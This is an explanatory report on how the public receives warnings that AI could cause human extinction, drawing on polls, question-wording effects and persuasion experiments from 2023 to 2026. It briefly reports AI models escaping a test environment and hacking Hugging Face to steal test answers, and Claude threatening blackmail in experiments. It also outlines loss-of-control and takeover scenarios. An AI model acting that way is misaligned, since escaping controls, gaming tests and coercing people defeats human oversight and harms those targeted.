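# How the public receives warnings of human extinction from AI, and when stronger claims cost the speaker credibility

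## The warnings and the people who heard them, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, AI researchers, campaigners and the heads of AI companies have issued *extinction warnings*, which are public statements that artificial intelligence could kill all or nearly all humans. Many of these speakers also warn of *smaller-scale harms*, which fall short of a global catastrophe, such as lost jobs, fraud, biased software and injury to a child. They want governments to act, so they need some of the public to believe them. Even the campaigners disagree about whether extinction warnings help or hurt their cause.

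### What the warnings describe

The argument that AI could cause human extinction starts with how engineers build it. To make a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, they run a fairly simple optimization procedure over trillions of words, adjusting billions of numbers until the program performs well. They don't write its behavior line by line, and nobody can tell from the numbers what the program will do in a new situation. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, draw the most drastic conclusion from this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

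Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, lays out the steps of the argument for doom. Training a system to succeed also trains it to behave as if it wanted things, just as a chess program behaves as if it wanted to win. The resulting aims may differ from the ones the engineers had in mind. Evolution, for example, favored humans who survived and reproduced, but humans turned out to crave ice cream. A system far more capable than any person, with odd aims and little use for people, would then win any conflict with them. Kraus finds this argument vivid but unproven. Nobody knows how hard it is to *align* such a system, or make its goals match what its makers intend. A misaligned system might still fail to overpower billions of people and other AIs. And the years before it exists may bring public alarm, laws and better safety methods. Kraus adds that even a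 small chance of extinction is arguably too high, and several of the best-known speakers base their warnings on such a chance rather than on certainty.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, surveys most of the range of harms from AI, of which extinction is the most extreme. People already suffer some of these harms. Criminals use AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images. Biased software also harms people now, but the 2026 edition, which has a narrower scope than its predecessor, leaves it out. The evidence on jobs up to late 2025 was mixed. AI could affect the tasks in about 60% of jobs in advanced economies. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on overall employment, but others found declining employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations.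 More severe risks include cyberattacks and weapons. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. This possibility is why discussions of AI risk include engineered pandemics.

The next danger is *loss of control*, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. It could happen fast, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's story of a program that steals a copy of itself and starts a plague. Bengio and colleagues say the fast kind requires systems with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them against human control, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a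 gradual form, in which AI systems gain more and more economic, cultural and governmental influence. Experts disagree about whether loss of control could plausibly result in extinction.

In February 2026 the same team judged that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities. That July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet through an unknown software flaw and broken into the company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face noticed and contained the intrusion on its own. Although people regained control, it has become harder to call such capabilities hypothetical.

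The scenarios also overlap. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), experts generally worry about two paths to catastrophe: people use powerful AI as a weapon, or they lose control of it. On the first path, smaller harms come before the catastrophe. A program that finds software flaws helps thieves, and a better one could help someone cripple a power grid. Listeners hear a change of subject when speakers go from hacking to extinction, though the speakers may feel they are still on the same one.

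### From the pause letter to the debate of September 2026

The sequence starts with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. It called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but no moratorium followed. The Decoder listed Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the signatories, who eventually numbered 31,810. The letter does not contain the word "extinction". In quick succession, it raises questions about propaganda, the automation of jobs, machine minds that might replace humans, and loss of control of civilization.

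On 1 May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks laid much of the groundwork for current AI, announced that he had left Google. He wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without weighing the effect on the company, according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). He feared fake images, lost jobs and machines smarter than people. He had thought such machines were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. This is a clear case of *escalation*, in which a speaker warns of a larger, more certain or more imminent danger than before, because Hinton now expected the danger sooner.

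Hinton's departure from Google also illustrates *source credibility*, which is how far an audience thinks a speaker knows the truth (expertise) and will tell it (trustworthiness). He had good things to say about the company too, and in an Associated Press story that The Christian Science Monitor ran as *Heed the warning signs* (2023), he said they would be "much more credible if I'm not at Google anymore". Leaving removed the reason to doubt his candor without changing how much he knew about AI.

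The shortest of the warnings, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, appeared on 30 May 2023. It states in one sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center, a nonprofit, wanted to make severe risks easier to talk about and to show how many experts took them seriously. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* counted over 350 signatories, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders did not sign.

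Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, soon turned from extinction to other risks. In remarks that CNN printed, he said systemic bias, misinformation and cyberattacks were important and also needed attention. This is an example of a *shift of scale*, a speaker's move between extinction and smaller-scale harms in either direction.

CNN's media newsletter complained that news organizations treated the statement as one more headline, and that some left it off their homepages. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) calls it apparently the most successful effort of its type at winning public and media attention. Both can be right if such efforts usually get little attention. The paper's search data suggest that they do, since searches for "AI extinction" stayed very rare throughout the period studied.

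Yudkowsky and Soares published their book on 16 September 2025, and it became a *New York Times* bestseller. They argue, with almost no hedging, that if anyone builds a superintelligence (a system that exceeds every human at almost every mental task) with anything like present methods, everyone will die, so governments should halt the research by treaty. Another open letter hosted by the Future of Life Institute, dated 22 September 2025, calls for a ban on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The letter has 134,015 signatures.

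In the next letter, "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. The letter mentions AI that outruns human understanding and control, but not extinction. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz said he thought this omission was deliberate and wise, because a blunter text would have lost signatures. Soares thought the letter played down the danger. He said experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilization is 2 to 20% or above 90%, and that someone would close a bridge if engineers disagreed that way about its safety.

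Six weeks later two Anthropic researchers were much blunter. Jacob Coxon resigned with a public post that accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company, publicly agreed. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", Hubinger wrote, and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. TechSpot reports that Hubinger considers the risk from current models low but fears a superintelligence that emerges once AI systems improve themselves.

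Hubinger's figure is a *p(doom)*, a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collects several more. Hinton has said 10 to 20%, Musk as much as 20%, and Amodei 25% that things go "really, really badly". These figures measure different things. Hubinger's covers the death of all humans within ten years, while Amodei's, as quoted, has no deadline and no definition of "badly". The estimates also vary widely. Kraus recalls Yudkowsky telling a newspaper columnist that the columnist had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI, while Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has put the chance of doom below 0.01%. Axios notes that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for deep uncertainty about something without precedent. Most people, however, know such odds from planes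 and medicines, where they would be unacceptable.

### Who warns and who objects

The warnings come from four overlapping groups. Academics such as Bengio and Russell have scientific standing. Campaigners such as Hendrycks, Yudkowsky and Soares run organizations that work to reduce the danger. Company heads sell the technology they warn about. Employees have firsthand knowledge of the laboratories, and those who leave no longer have an employer's business to protect. Hinton is both an academic and a former employee.

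The campaigners disagree about tone. The blog Astral Codex Ten, reviewing the book, described incrementalists who believe that moderation keeps them on speaking terms with universities, industry and government. People at MIRI believe that the public is tired of evasive, focus-grouped language and might rise up if someone made the case plainly. Both camps hold their views sincerely, and each also thinks its own message is better public relations. They could both be right about public relations, but only for different audiences.

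The critics have less in common than the speakers do. Some study the harms of existing systems. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute told the Associated Press in 2023 that those harms fall unevenly and deepen inequality. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute went further, arguing in Popular Science that talk of hypothetical extinction distracts the public and regulators from concrete damage, a claim called the *distraction hypothesis*. Hendrycks replied that attending only to present harms would be as reckless as ignoring them. Optimists such as LeCun doubt that the danger is real. Some critics also see the warnings as marketing. Baker called the 2023 statement "self-serving hype", and many people read Hubinger's post the same way, weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public.

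### Belief, trust and action

In an essay, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff called the statement of May 2023 a form of bluffing and declined to believe it. But in an email to Popular Science, he allowed that most of the signatories mean well.

Conversely, a warning could raise belief in the danger while lowering trust in the speaker's company. Axios compares Hubinger's post to a safety chief at Boeing telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. A passenger who believed the warning could admire the safety chief and trust them more for giving it, but stop trusting Boeing because of it.

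Around 60% of people in various polls say that loss of control over AI concerns them, but AI has low *salience*, meaning that people rank it low among the problems they consider important. In a five-country survey from June 2025 that Trippenbach and colleagues draw on, people placed it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. *Mobilization*, meaning political action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative, had not followed on a mass scale by late 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues blame the subject of extinction itself. That explanation is much more open to dispute than the gap between concern and priority, because they work on communication strategy and want a different message, and they cannot show what the public would have done without the warnings.

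People can also act without believing the warnings of extinction. An employee with no settled view on extinction could sign the letter "Pacing the Frontier", and thezvi counts that among the letter's merits.

A survey that asks only whether people worry about AI reveals little about their belief in the danger, their trust in the speaker or their willingness to act. To measure belief, a researcher has to ask how likely people think the danger is and how soon they expect it. To measure trust, the researcher has to ask separately about a particular speaker's knowledge and honesty, because Hinton's departure was relevant to his honesty but not to his knowledge. What people do is a more reliable measure of their willingness to act than what they tell a pollster they would do. These differences also matter to speakers, because a warning that frightens people and makes them trust the speaker less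 may suit a campaigner who needs one burst of alarm, but not one who has to return to the same people next year with a different message.

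## What polls show about belief in AI extinction

Pollsters have asked Americans about extinction from AI many times since 2023. They tend to ask whether people are concerned about it or think it could happen, and seldom ask for both a probability and a date. The share of Americans who seem to believe in the danger ranges from 9% to about three-quarters, mostly because the questions are worded differently. Changes in people's opinions explain much less of the spread.

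### The polls of September 2026

After a researcher's resignation from Anthropic put extinction in the news in September 2026, several pollsters asked about it within weeks. The highest figure appears in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September, in which 73% of Americans were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all.

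Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing the harm themselves. More people chose humans, by 52% to 33%. Many of the 73% may therefore have been thinking of a terrorist with an AI-designed virus rather than a program that nobody can switch off. Yudkowsky and Soares warn about the second danger, and the poll doesn't show that all of those people accept their argument.

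The 33% also leaves out some people who fear autonomous AI, because respondents had to choose. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Harming people is much less extreme than killing everyone, so this result is weak evidence about belief in extinction. The same respondents wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

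The most informative answers come from a poll for *Politico*, which the London firm Public First conducted online among 2,064 US adults on 13–15 September. Respondents rated the risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it almost certain, 20% called it significant and 26% called it moderate, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. A writer could just as accurately report that 37% saw at least a significant risk, or that 17% thought destruction almost certain. The choice of threshold changes the result far more than the poll's margin of error, which is 2.2 percentage points.

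### How the wording moves the number

Polls find the most agreement when they ask what AI "could" do. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reports that when YouGov asked registered voters in August 2023 whether AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed it could. Someone who puts the chance at 1%, or who expects the danger in three hundred years, can honestly agree with that. "Threaten" weakens the claim further, since people can survive a threat. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity's future, has the same weakness.

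Concern about an event is different from belief that it is likely, because concern also depends on how bad the event would be, roughly as the product of the two. Someone who puts extinction at 2% may reasonably be more concerned about it than about a burglary they consider probable. People can also think an event is likely without being concerned about it. In April 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 US adult citizens about nine possible causes of human extinction. 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to cause it, but only 42% were concerned about that, perhaps because believers don't fear such an ending. For AI, 46% were concerned and 44% thought it at least somewhat likely, but these weren't necessarily the same people.

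YouGov ran that survey partly to check an earlier one. A few days before, it had asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Critics on social media pointed out that earlier questions had primed respondents by mentioning AI overtaking human intelligence and an open letter that warned of "profound risks to society and humanity". The question also seemed to presuppose the danger. For the second survey, YouGov therefore removed the question on intelligence, moved the one on the letter to the end, and first asked whether AI could end humanity at all. The 10% of respondents who said this was impossible skipped the question about concern. This time, 18% of the sample were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, for the same total of 46%.

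That is good evidence that the order of the questions did not create the concern, but it doesn't show that the concern is strongly held. In the same survey, 25% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity, and one in ten were that concerned about all nine causes. Some people apparently say they are concerned about any cause a pollster names.

Naming a cause also raises concern by itself. A vivid cause is easier to picture than extinction in the abstract. Before YouGov mentioned any cause, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Once it named nuclear weapons, 66% were concerned that they would cause it. If people answered consistently, the second figure would be no higher than the first, because anyone who fears extinction by nuclear weapons fears extinction. YouGov calls this an example of the *conjunction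 fallacy*, the error of judging a specific event more probable than the general one that includes it.

The effect reverses when a pollster makes the cause vaguer. In February and March 2026 YouGov repeated the question with "a technology" in place of "AI", and 41% of 2,177 adult citizens were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov's full results, *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), show that 14% were not sure. Nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and AI are all technologies, so logically the figure should have been well above 41%. Respondents probably answered about whatever technology came to mind, which for many would have been a phone.

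Polls that use the word "likely" have also produced very different results, even though they ask about probability directly. In October 2025, a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News found that 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). Eight months later, a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine *The Argument* found that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

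Americans' fear probably did not fall by half in eight months. One poll surveyed adults and the other surveyed registered voters. The wording may also matter, since "destroy humanity" may suggest a ruin of civilization that some people would survive, while "go extinct" rules out survivors. "Somewhat likely" has no fixed meaning either, so one respondent might apply it to Hubinger's chance of more than 10% within a decade, while another might call that chance unlikely. A pollster could avoid this problem by asking for a number, though many people find small probabilities hard to judge.

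In the Yahoo survey, the same people answered questions about extinction and loss of control on the same scale, so the results can be compared. Of those surveyed, 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. At least a tenth of the sample therefore expected people to lose control of AI, which is the second-to-last step in the argument for extinction, without expecting AI to destroy them.

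Agreement falls further when the claim is stated as a certainty. The Economist/YouGov poll of 29 May to 1 June 2026 included Yudkowsky's claim that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. YouGov (2026) reports that 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It* (2026) gives the sample as 1,604 adult citizens. Respondents did not know whose claim it was, so their opinion of Yudkowsky could not affect their answers, which makes the result a cleaner measure of belief than most. YouGov concludes from it that most Americans don't see AI as an existential threat. That goes too far, because someone who thinks superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of killing everyone would also disagree with Yudkowsky's claim.

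Fewer people also expect extinction when a poll asks about the near future. In YouGov's survey of April 2023, 51% thought the human race at least somewhat likely to end within a thousand years, from any cause, but only 18% said the same of the next ten years. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, asked 2,444 US adults specifically about extinction from AI on 14 April 2023, and estimated that 9% of Americans expected it within ten years. In the same month, 46% told YouGov they were concerned about extinction from AI. Much of the public evidently regarded it as worrying but distant in 2023. Nearly all of the warnings and incidents came after the Rethink Priorities poll, so the 9% can't be used as a measure of opinion now.

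Finally, a pollster can ask people to choose among dangers. In August 2025 YouGov asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three likeliest causes of human extinction from a list. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic, 22% an asteroid and 16% robots or artificial intelligence. Two months earlier, in a survey that did not make people choose, 43% were concerned about AI ending the human race. A person can worry about AI and still think three other things are more likely to kill everyone, so the drop from 43% to 16% does not mean the concern was fake. But making people choose does screen out those who are concerned about everything. Only 2% chose alien invasion, although 25% had been concerned about it when YouGov asked in 2023.

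The table arranges these results from the highest to the lowest. All of the samples are American.

| What people agreed to | Poll and date | Sample | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | YouGov in WIOD, August 2023 | registered voters | 75% of Democrats, 78% of Republicans |
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | adults | 73% |
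| At least a moderate risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | *Politico* in The Express Tribune, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | 63% |
| AI threatens humanity's future | Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | adults | 61% |
| Somewhat or very likely that AI destroys humanity | Yahoo/YouGov in SmarterArticles, October 2025 | 1,770 adults | 53% |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
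| At least somewhat likely that AI ends the human race | YouGov, April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 44% |
| Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race | YouGov, February–March 2026 | 2,177 adult citizens | 41% |
| Likely that humanity goes extinct because of AI | *The Argument* in Jain, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | 27% |
| If anybody builds superintelligence, everyone will die | YouGov, May–June 2026 | 1,604 adult citizens | 22% |
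| AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | YouGov, August 2025 | 1,128 adult citizens | 16% |
| Expect extinction from AI within ten years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 adults | 9% |

Some changes in a question's wording make little difference. In its second survey of April 2023, YouGov randomly gave respondents one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. The question alone got 57% support, a version that mentioned the technology leaders' letter and their fears got 61%, and one that also included the critics' reply got 60%. Those differences are too small to mean much in a sample of 1,000 split three ways. Adding an argument to a question seems to matter less than changing what it asks people to commit to.

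### Whether belief has risen since 2023

YouGov's question about concern that AI will end the human race has the longest record and allows the fairest comparison over time. The share who were very or somewhat concerned was 46% in April 2023. It had fallen to 36% among 1,110 adults surveyed from 27 November to 3 December 2024, as MarketingProfs reports. It was 37% in March 2025 (YouGov, 2025) and 43% among 1,112 adult citizens surveyed on 27–30 June 2025 (YouGov, 2025).

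Chance variation in either poll can make opinion seem to change when it hasn't. If two separate polls have margins of error *a* and *b*, the margin of error on the difference between them is √(*a*² + *b*²), or about 5.7 points when each margin is about 4. The 6-point rise between March and June 2025 only just exceeds that. The 10-point fall after April 2023 is much less likely to be due to chance, especially since the first poll was so large.

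Concern about extinction therefore fell in the year and a half after the best-known warnings of 2023, and had largely recovered by the summer of 2025. The attention that followed ChatGPT's release and the pause letter may have raised the first figure, and people may have worried less as they got used to chatbots. The polls can't confirm either explanation, but they rule out a steady climb in belief since 2023.

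YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, but barely changed among conservatives (45% to 44%). Unless moderates became much less worried over the same period, the national figure is probably higher than it was in 2023.

Other apparent rises reflect differences in question wording. YouGov's 46% in 2023 and Quinnipiac's 73% in 2026 aren't comparable, because YouGov asked about AI that "will cause the end" of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked about AI that could potentially threaten survival. YouGov's 43% in June 2025 and the Yahoo survey's 53% that October aren't comparable either, because one figure counts concern and the other counts judgments of likelihood. Different wording can also hide a change in opinion. The Reuters/Ipsos figure of 61% from May 2023 is close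 to *Politico*'s 63% from September 2026, but *Politico*'s poll offered degrees of risk and counted the moderate one, so comparing the two doesn't reveal whether opinion moved.

### Who believes it

In 2023, views on whether AI threatened humanity differed little by party or ideology. Republicans were 3 points more likely than Democrats to think that AI could someday threaten the human race, and conservatives were 3 points more likely than liberals to be concerned that it would end humanity. In October 2025, a study by Clearer Thinking still found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI. The study's demographic factors together explained only 8% of the differences in people's concern.

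By 2026, a split had appeared between Democrats and Republicans. In YouGov's survey about "a technology", 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. In the *Politico* poll that September, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. The gap looks wider in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), where 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. That question covers AI risks in general, and "very serious" leaves out people with milder worries, so its 24-point gap between the parties is compatible with the 10-point gap in the *Politico* poll.

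In YouGov's comparison with 2023, the split opened because liberals became more worried, while conservatives' worry didn't fall. One plausible reason is that Trump has played down fears about AI, and people tend to take cues from politicians they like or dislike. Another is that liberals have grown more hostile to technology companies in general. The polls don't test either explanation. Most Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, even though Trump had dismissed it.

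The partisan split can also reverse depending on the question. When YouGov asked for the three most likely causes of human extinction in August 2025, 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans chose AI, while 56% of Democrats and only 12% of Republicans chose climate change. The gap on AI is barely larger than chance would produce in groups of that size, and it may exist mainly because more Democrats used one of their three choices on climate change.

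Age made a larger difference than politics in 2023. In YouGov's second survey that April, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and older. Part of the gap comes from different expectations, since 30% of the younger group and 13% of the older group thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within a decade from any cause. But the gap in concern about extinction in general was wider, at 62% to 29%, so younger people also seemed to mind the prospect more, perhaps because they expect to be alive for longer.

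People who used AI were also more worried. In the same survey, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never did. MarketingProfs reports that in late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned. Learning about AI may make people more worried, or worried people may read more about it. Age could also explain some of the difference if the heaviest users are young. In any case, frequent use is poor evidence that someone dismisses the danger. In the Yahoo survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, so many Americans must find AI helpful and also worry that it could cause extinction.

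### General concern, in the United States and elsewhere

Far more Americans are uneasy about AI than expect it to kill them, and the unease has grown more steadily. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports that in June 2025, half of Americans felt more concern than excitement about AI's growing role in everyday life, compared with 37% four years earlier. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), based on a survey of 22–28 June 2026, reports that concern among young adults was still climbing and that worry about lost jobs was rising.

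The level of concern that polls find also depends on wording. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 March, found that 80% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI. YouGov's *AI* (2026), conducted that same week, asked 1,099 adult citizens to choose any number of feelings about advances in AI from a list, and 54% chose "cautious" while 47% chose "concerned". A scale that includes "somewhat concerned" counts people who would not choose "concerned" from a list.

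Public concern about AI covers much besides extinction. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press report of 8 October, gives the share of adults who thought so as 64%, while 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. One respondent, a truck driver in Minnesota, named the loss of jobs, including his own, as his main concern. An extinction campaigner could cite the 64%, but that figure includes people, such as the truck driver, whose main concern is not extinction.

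When YouGov asked about technology's effects in early 2026, 84% of respondents were concerned about misinformation, 83% about personal privacy and 79% about children's development. About half as many, 41%, were concerned that a technology would end the human race. This gap alone doesn't mean that extinction warnings take attention away from the smaller-scale harms.

General opinion of AI can also change little during a burst of extinction news. In Quinnipiac's poll of 30 September 2026, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. People may not connect September's warnings of human extinction with their daily lives.

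Less evidence comes from outside the United States, and much of it concerns AI in general. After the warnings of September 2026, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in Britain. This matches the American trend in general concern, but the impact of AI includes jobs and fraud as well as extinction, so the finding can't show whether Britons have come to believe the extinction warnings. The five-country survey of June 2025 that Trippenbach and colleagues used is limited in a different way, because it measured how people rank AI among other problems.

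### Why people rejected the statement of 2023

Poll percentages also don't show why people answered as they did. In 2023 Rethink Priorities asked Americans about the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and sorted the reasons people gave for disagreeing with it. Some thought other problems deserved priority, some did not believe AI would cause extinction, and others thought it might become a danger but was not one yet.

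Only the second group rejected the danger itself. The statement claims that AI carries a risk of extinction and that this risk ranks with pandemics and nuclear war, and a person can accept only the first claim. Someone who put climate change or poverty ahead of AI may still have thought extinction possible. Those who answered "not yet" disagreed about timing, which is consistent with the finding that 9% expected extinction within ten years.

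These people would also need different reasons to change their minds. An explanation of how an AI system could overpower humanity might persuade someone who doubts that it is possible, but it would add little for someone who already accepts the possibility and worries more about the climate. Someone who thinks the danger is decades away might respond to evidence of faster progress. They might also remember if a speaker names a date and nothing happens by then.

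## What a single warning does to belief

People who answer polls have already heard about AI from the news, films, colleagues and chatbots, so a poll can't show how any one warning affected them. Researchers therefore give people a warning and measure its effect on their opinions. In the simplest design, they ask the same people the same questions before and after the warning. In a stronger design, they choose at random who gets the warning and compare those people with a *control group* that doesn't, so the groups differ only by chance and by the warning. In both designs, belief in the danger usually rises, though by less than some of the best-known figures suggest.

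### Headlines, videos and articles

The largest of these studies is also one of the best designed. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American. One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about AI's current harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite all the headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so the headlines differed mainly in content.

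People who read the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing such a catastrophe than the control group did. On a five-point scale, the difference was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many, a few will look true by luck, so they applied a stricter test of significance, and both results passed it. A difference of 0.31 points on a ten-point scale did not. A quarter of a point is about 6% of the range of a five-point scale, while 0.31 points is only about 3% of the range of a ten-point scale.

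The question behind this small rise asked how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm. As with poll questions about what AI "could" do, someone could accept the capability without expecting extinction to happen. Hoes and Gilardi later asked about likelihood separately, but they describe only the effect on capability as consistent. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about AI's present harms.

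An older study found a larger effect, but its evidence is weaker. In 2023 Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public awareness of existential risks, surveyed 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century, before and after reading a news article or watching a video about the danger. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles did.

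Georgiadis also asked people to rank the events that could cause human extinction. After the article or video, an average of 40% of participants ranked AI higher than before or mentioned it for the first time. This is poor evidence of belief, because someone who has just watched a video about AI and extinction has AI in mind and may well list it even if the video wasn't persuasive.

The percentages are better evidence, but they are open to a *demand effect*, in which participants guess what answer the researcher hopes for and give it. This was easy to guess here, because people gave a number before seeing a warning and again afterwards. Nobody can tell how much of the rise of 6.8 percentage points came from persuasion rather than politeness. Hoes and Gilardi's participants could also guess what the headlines were about, but most of the comparisons in their experiments were between different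 people, so they didn't depend on anyone revising an earlier answer.

The Dutch and American participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. A reader of the Existential Risk Observatory's summary warned that Prolific's participants are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Other readers noticed that a CNN clip featuring the physicist Stephen Hawking had done especially well. One attributed this to Hawking's reputation, and another to the smooth delivery of the writer James Barrat, who also appeared in the clip. The clips and articles differed in length, speaker and argument, so the test can't separate the effect of the message from the effect of the speaker.

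A more recent study gave people much more to read. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, and found little effect. To check that one reading session could change anybody's mind at all, they also gave a "Doomsday" packet to 100 Americans with no background in computer science between January and May 2026, and analyzed the answers of the 97 who passed a reading test.

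The packet held excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks by Hendrycks and two co-authors, *The New York Times*' report on Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's account of experiments in which its model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. Afterwards, people viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe. The *Bayes factor* for the first change was 147,324, meaning the answers were that many times more probable if opinions had shifted than if they hadn't. For the second, it was about 37.

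The result on safety testing is weaker than its Bayes factor suggests. Participants answered different questions about testing before and after the reading, and everyone got the two sets in the same order, so some of the change may come from the questions. The larger result, on AI's effect on society, doesn't have this problem because participants answered the same question both times, but there was no control group to rule out a demand effect.

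Hou and colleagues did not ask about extinction. Their closest items were statements about loss of control, such as the claim that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI systems. The evidence was too weak to show whether people's views on those statements changed. Their views on who bears responsibility when AI does harm hardly changed on two of the three measures, and their overall view on whether AI would replace human workers barely changed either. The packet evidently made people feel worse about AI, but it's unclear whether it made them more likely to expect the catastrophe it described.

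### A talk at Harvard

The best-known figure for the effect of a warning comes from a public talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the danger rose from 50% to 70%. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes, raising objections collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

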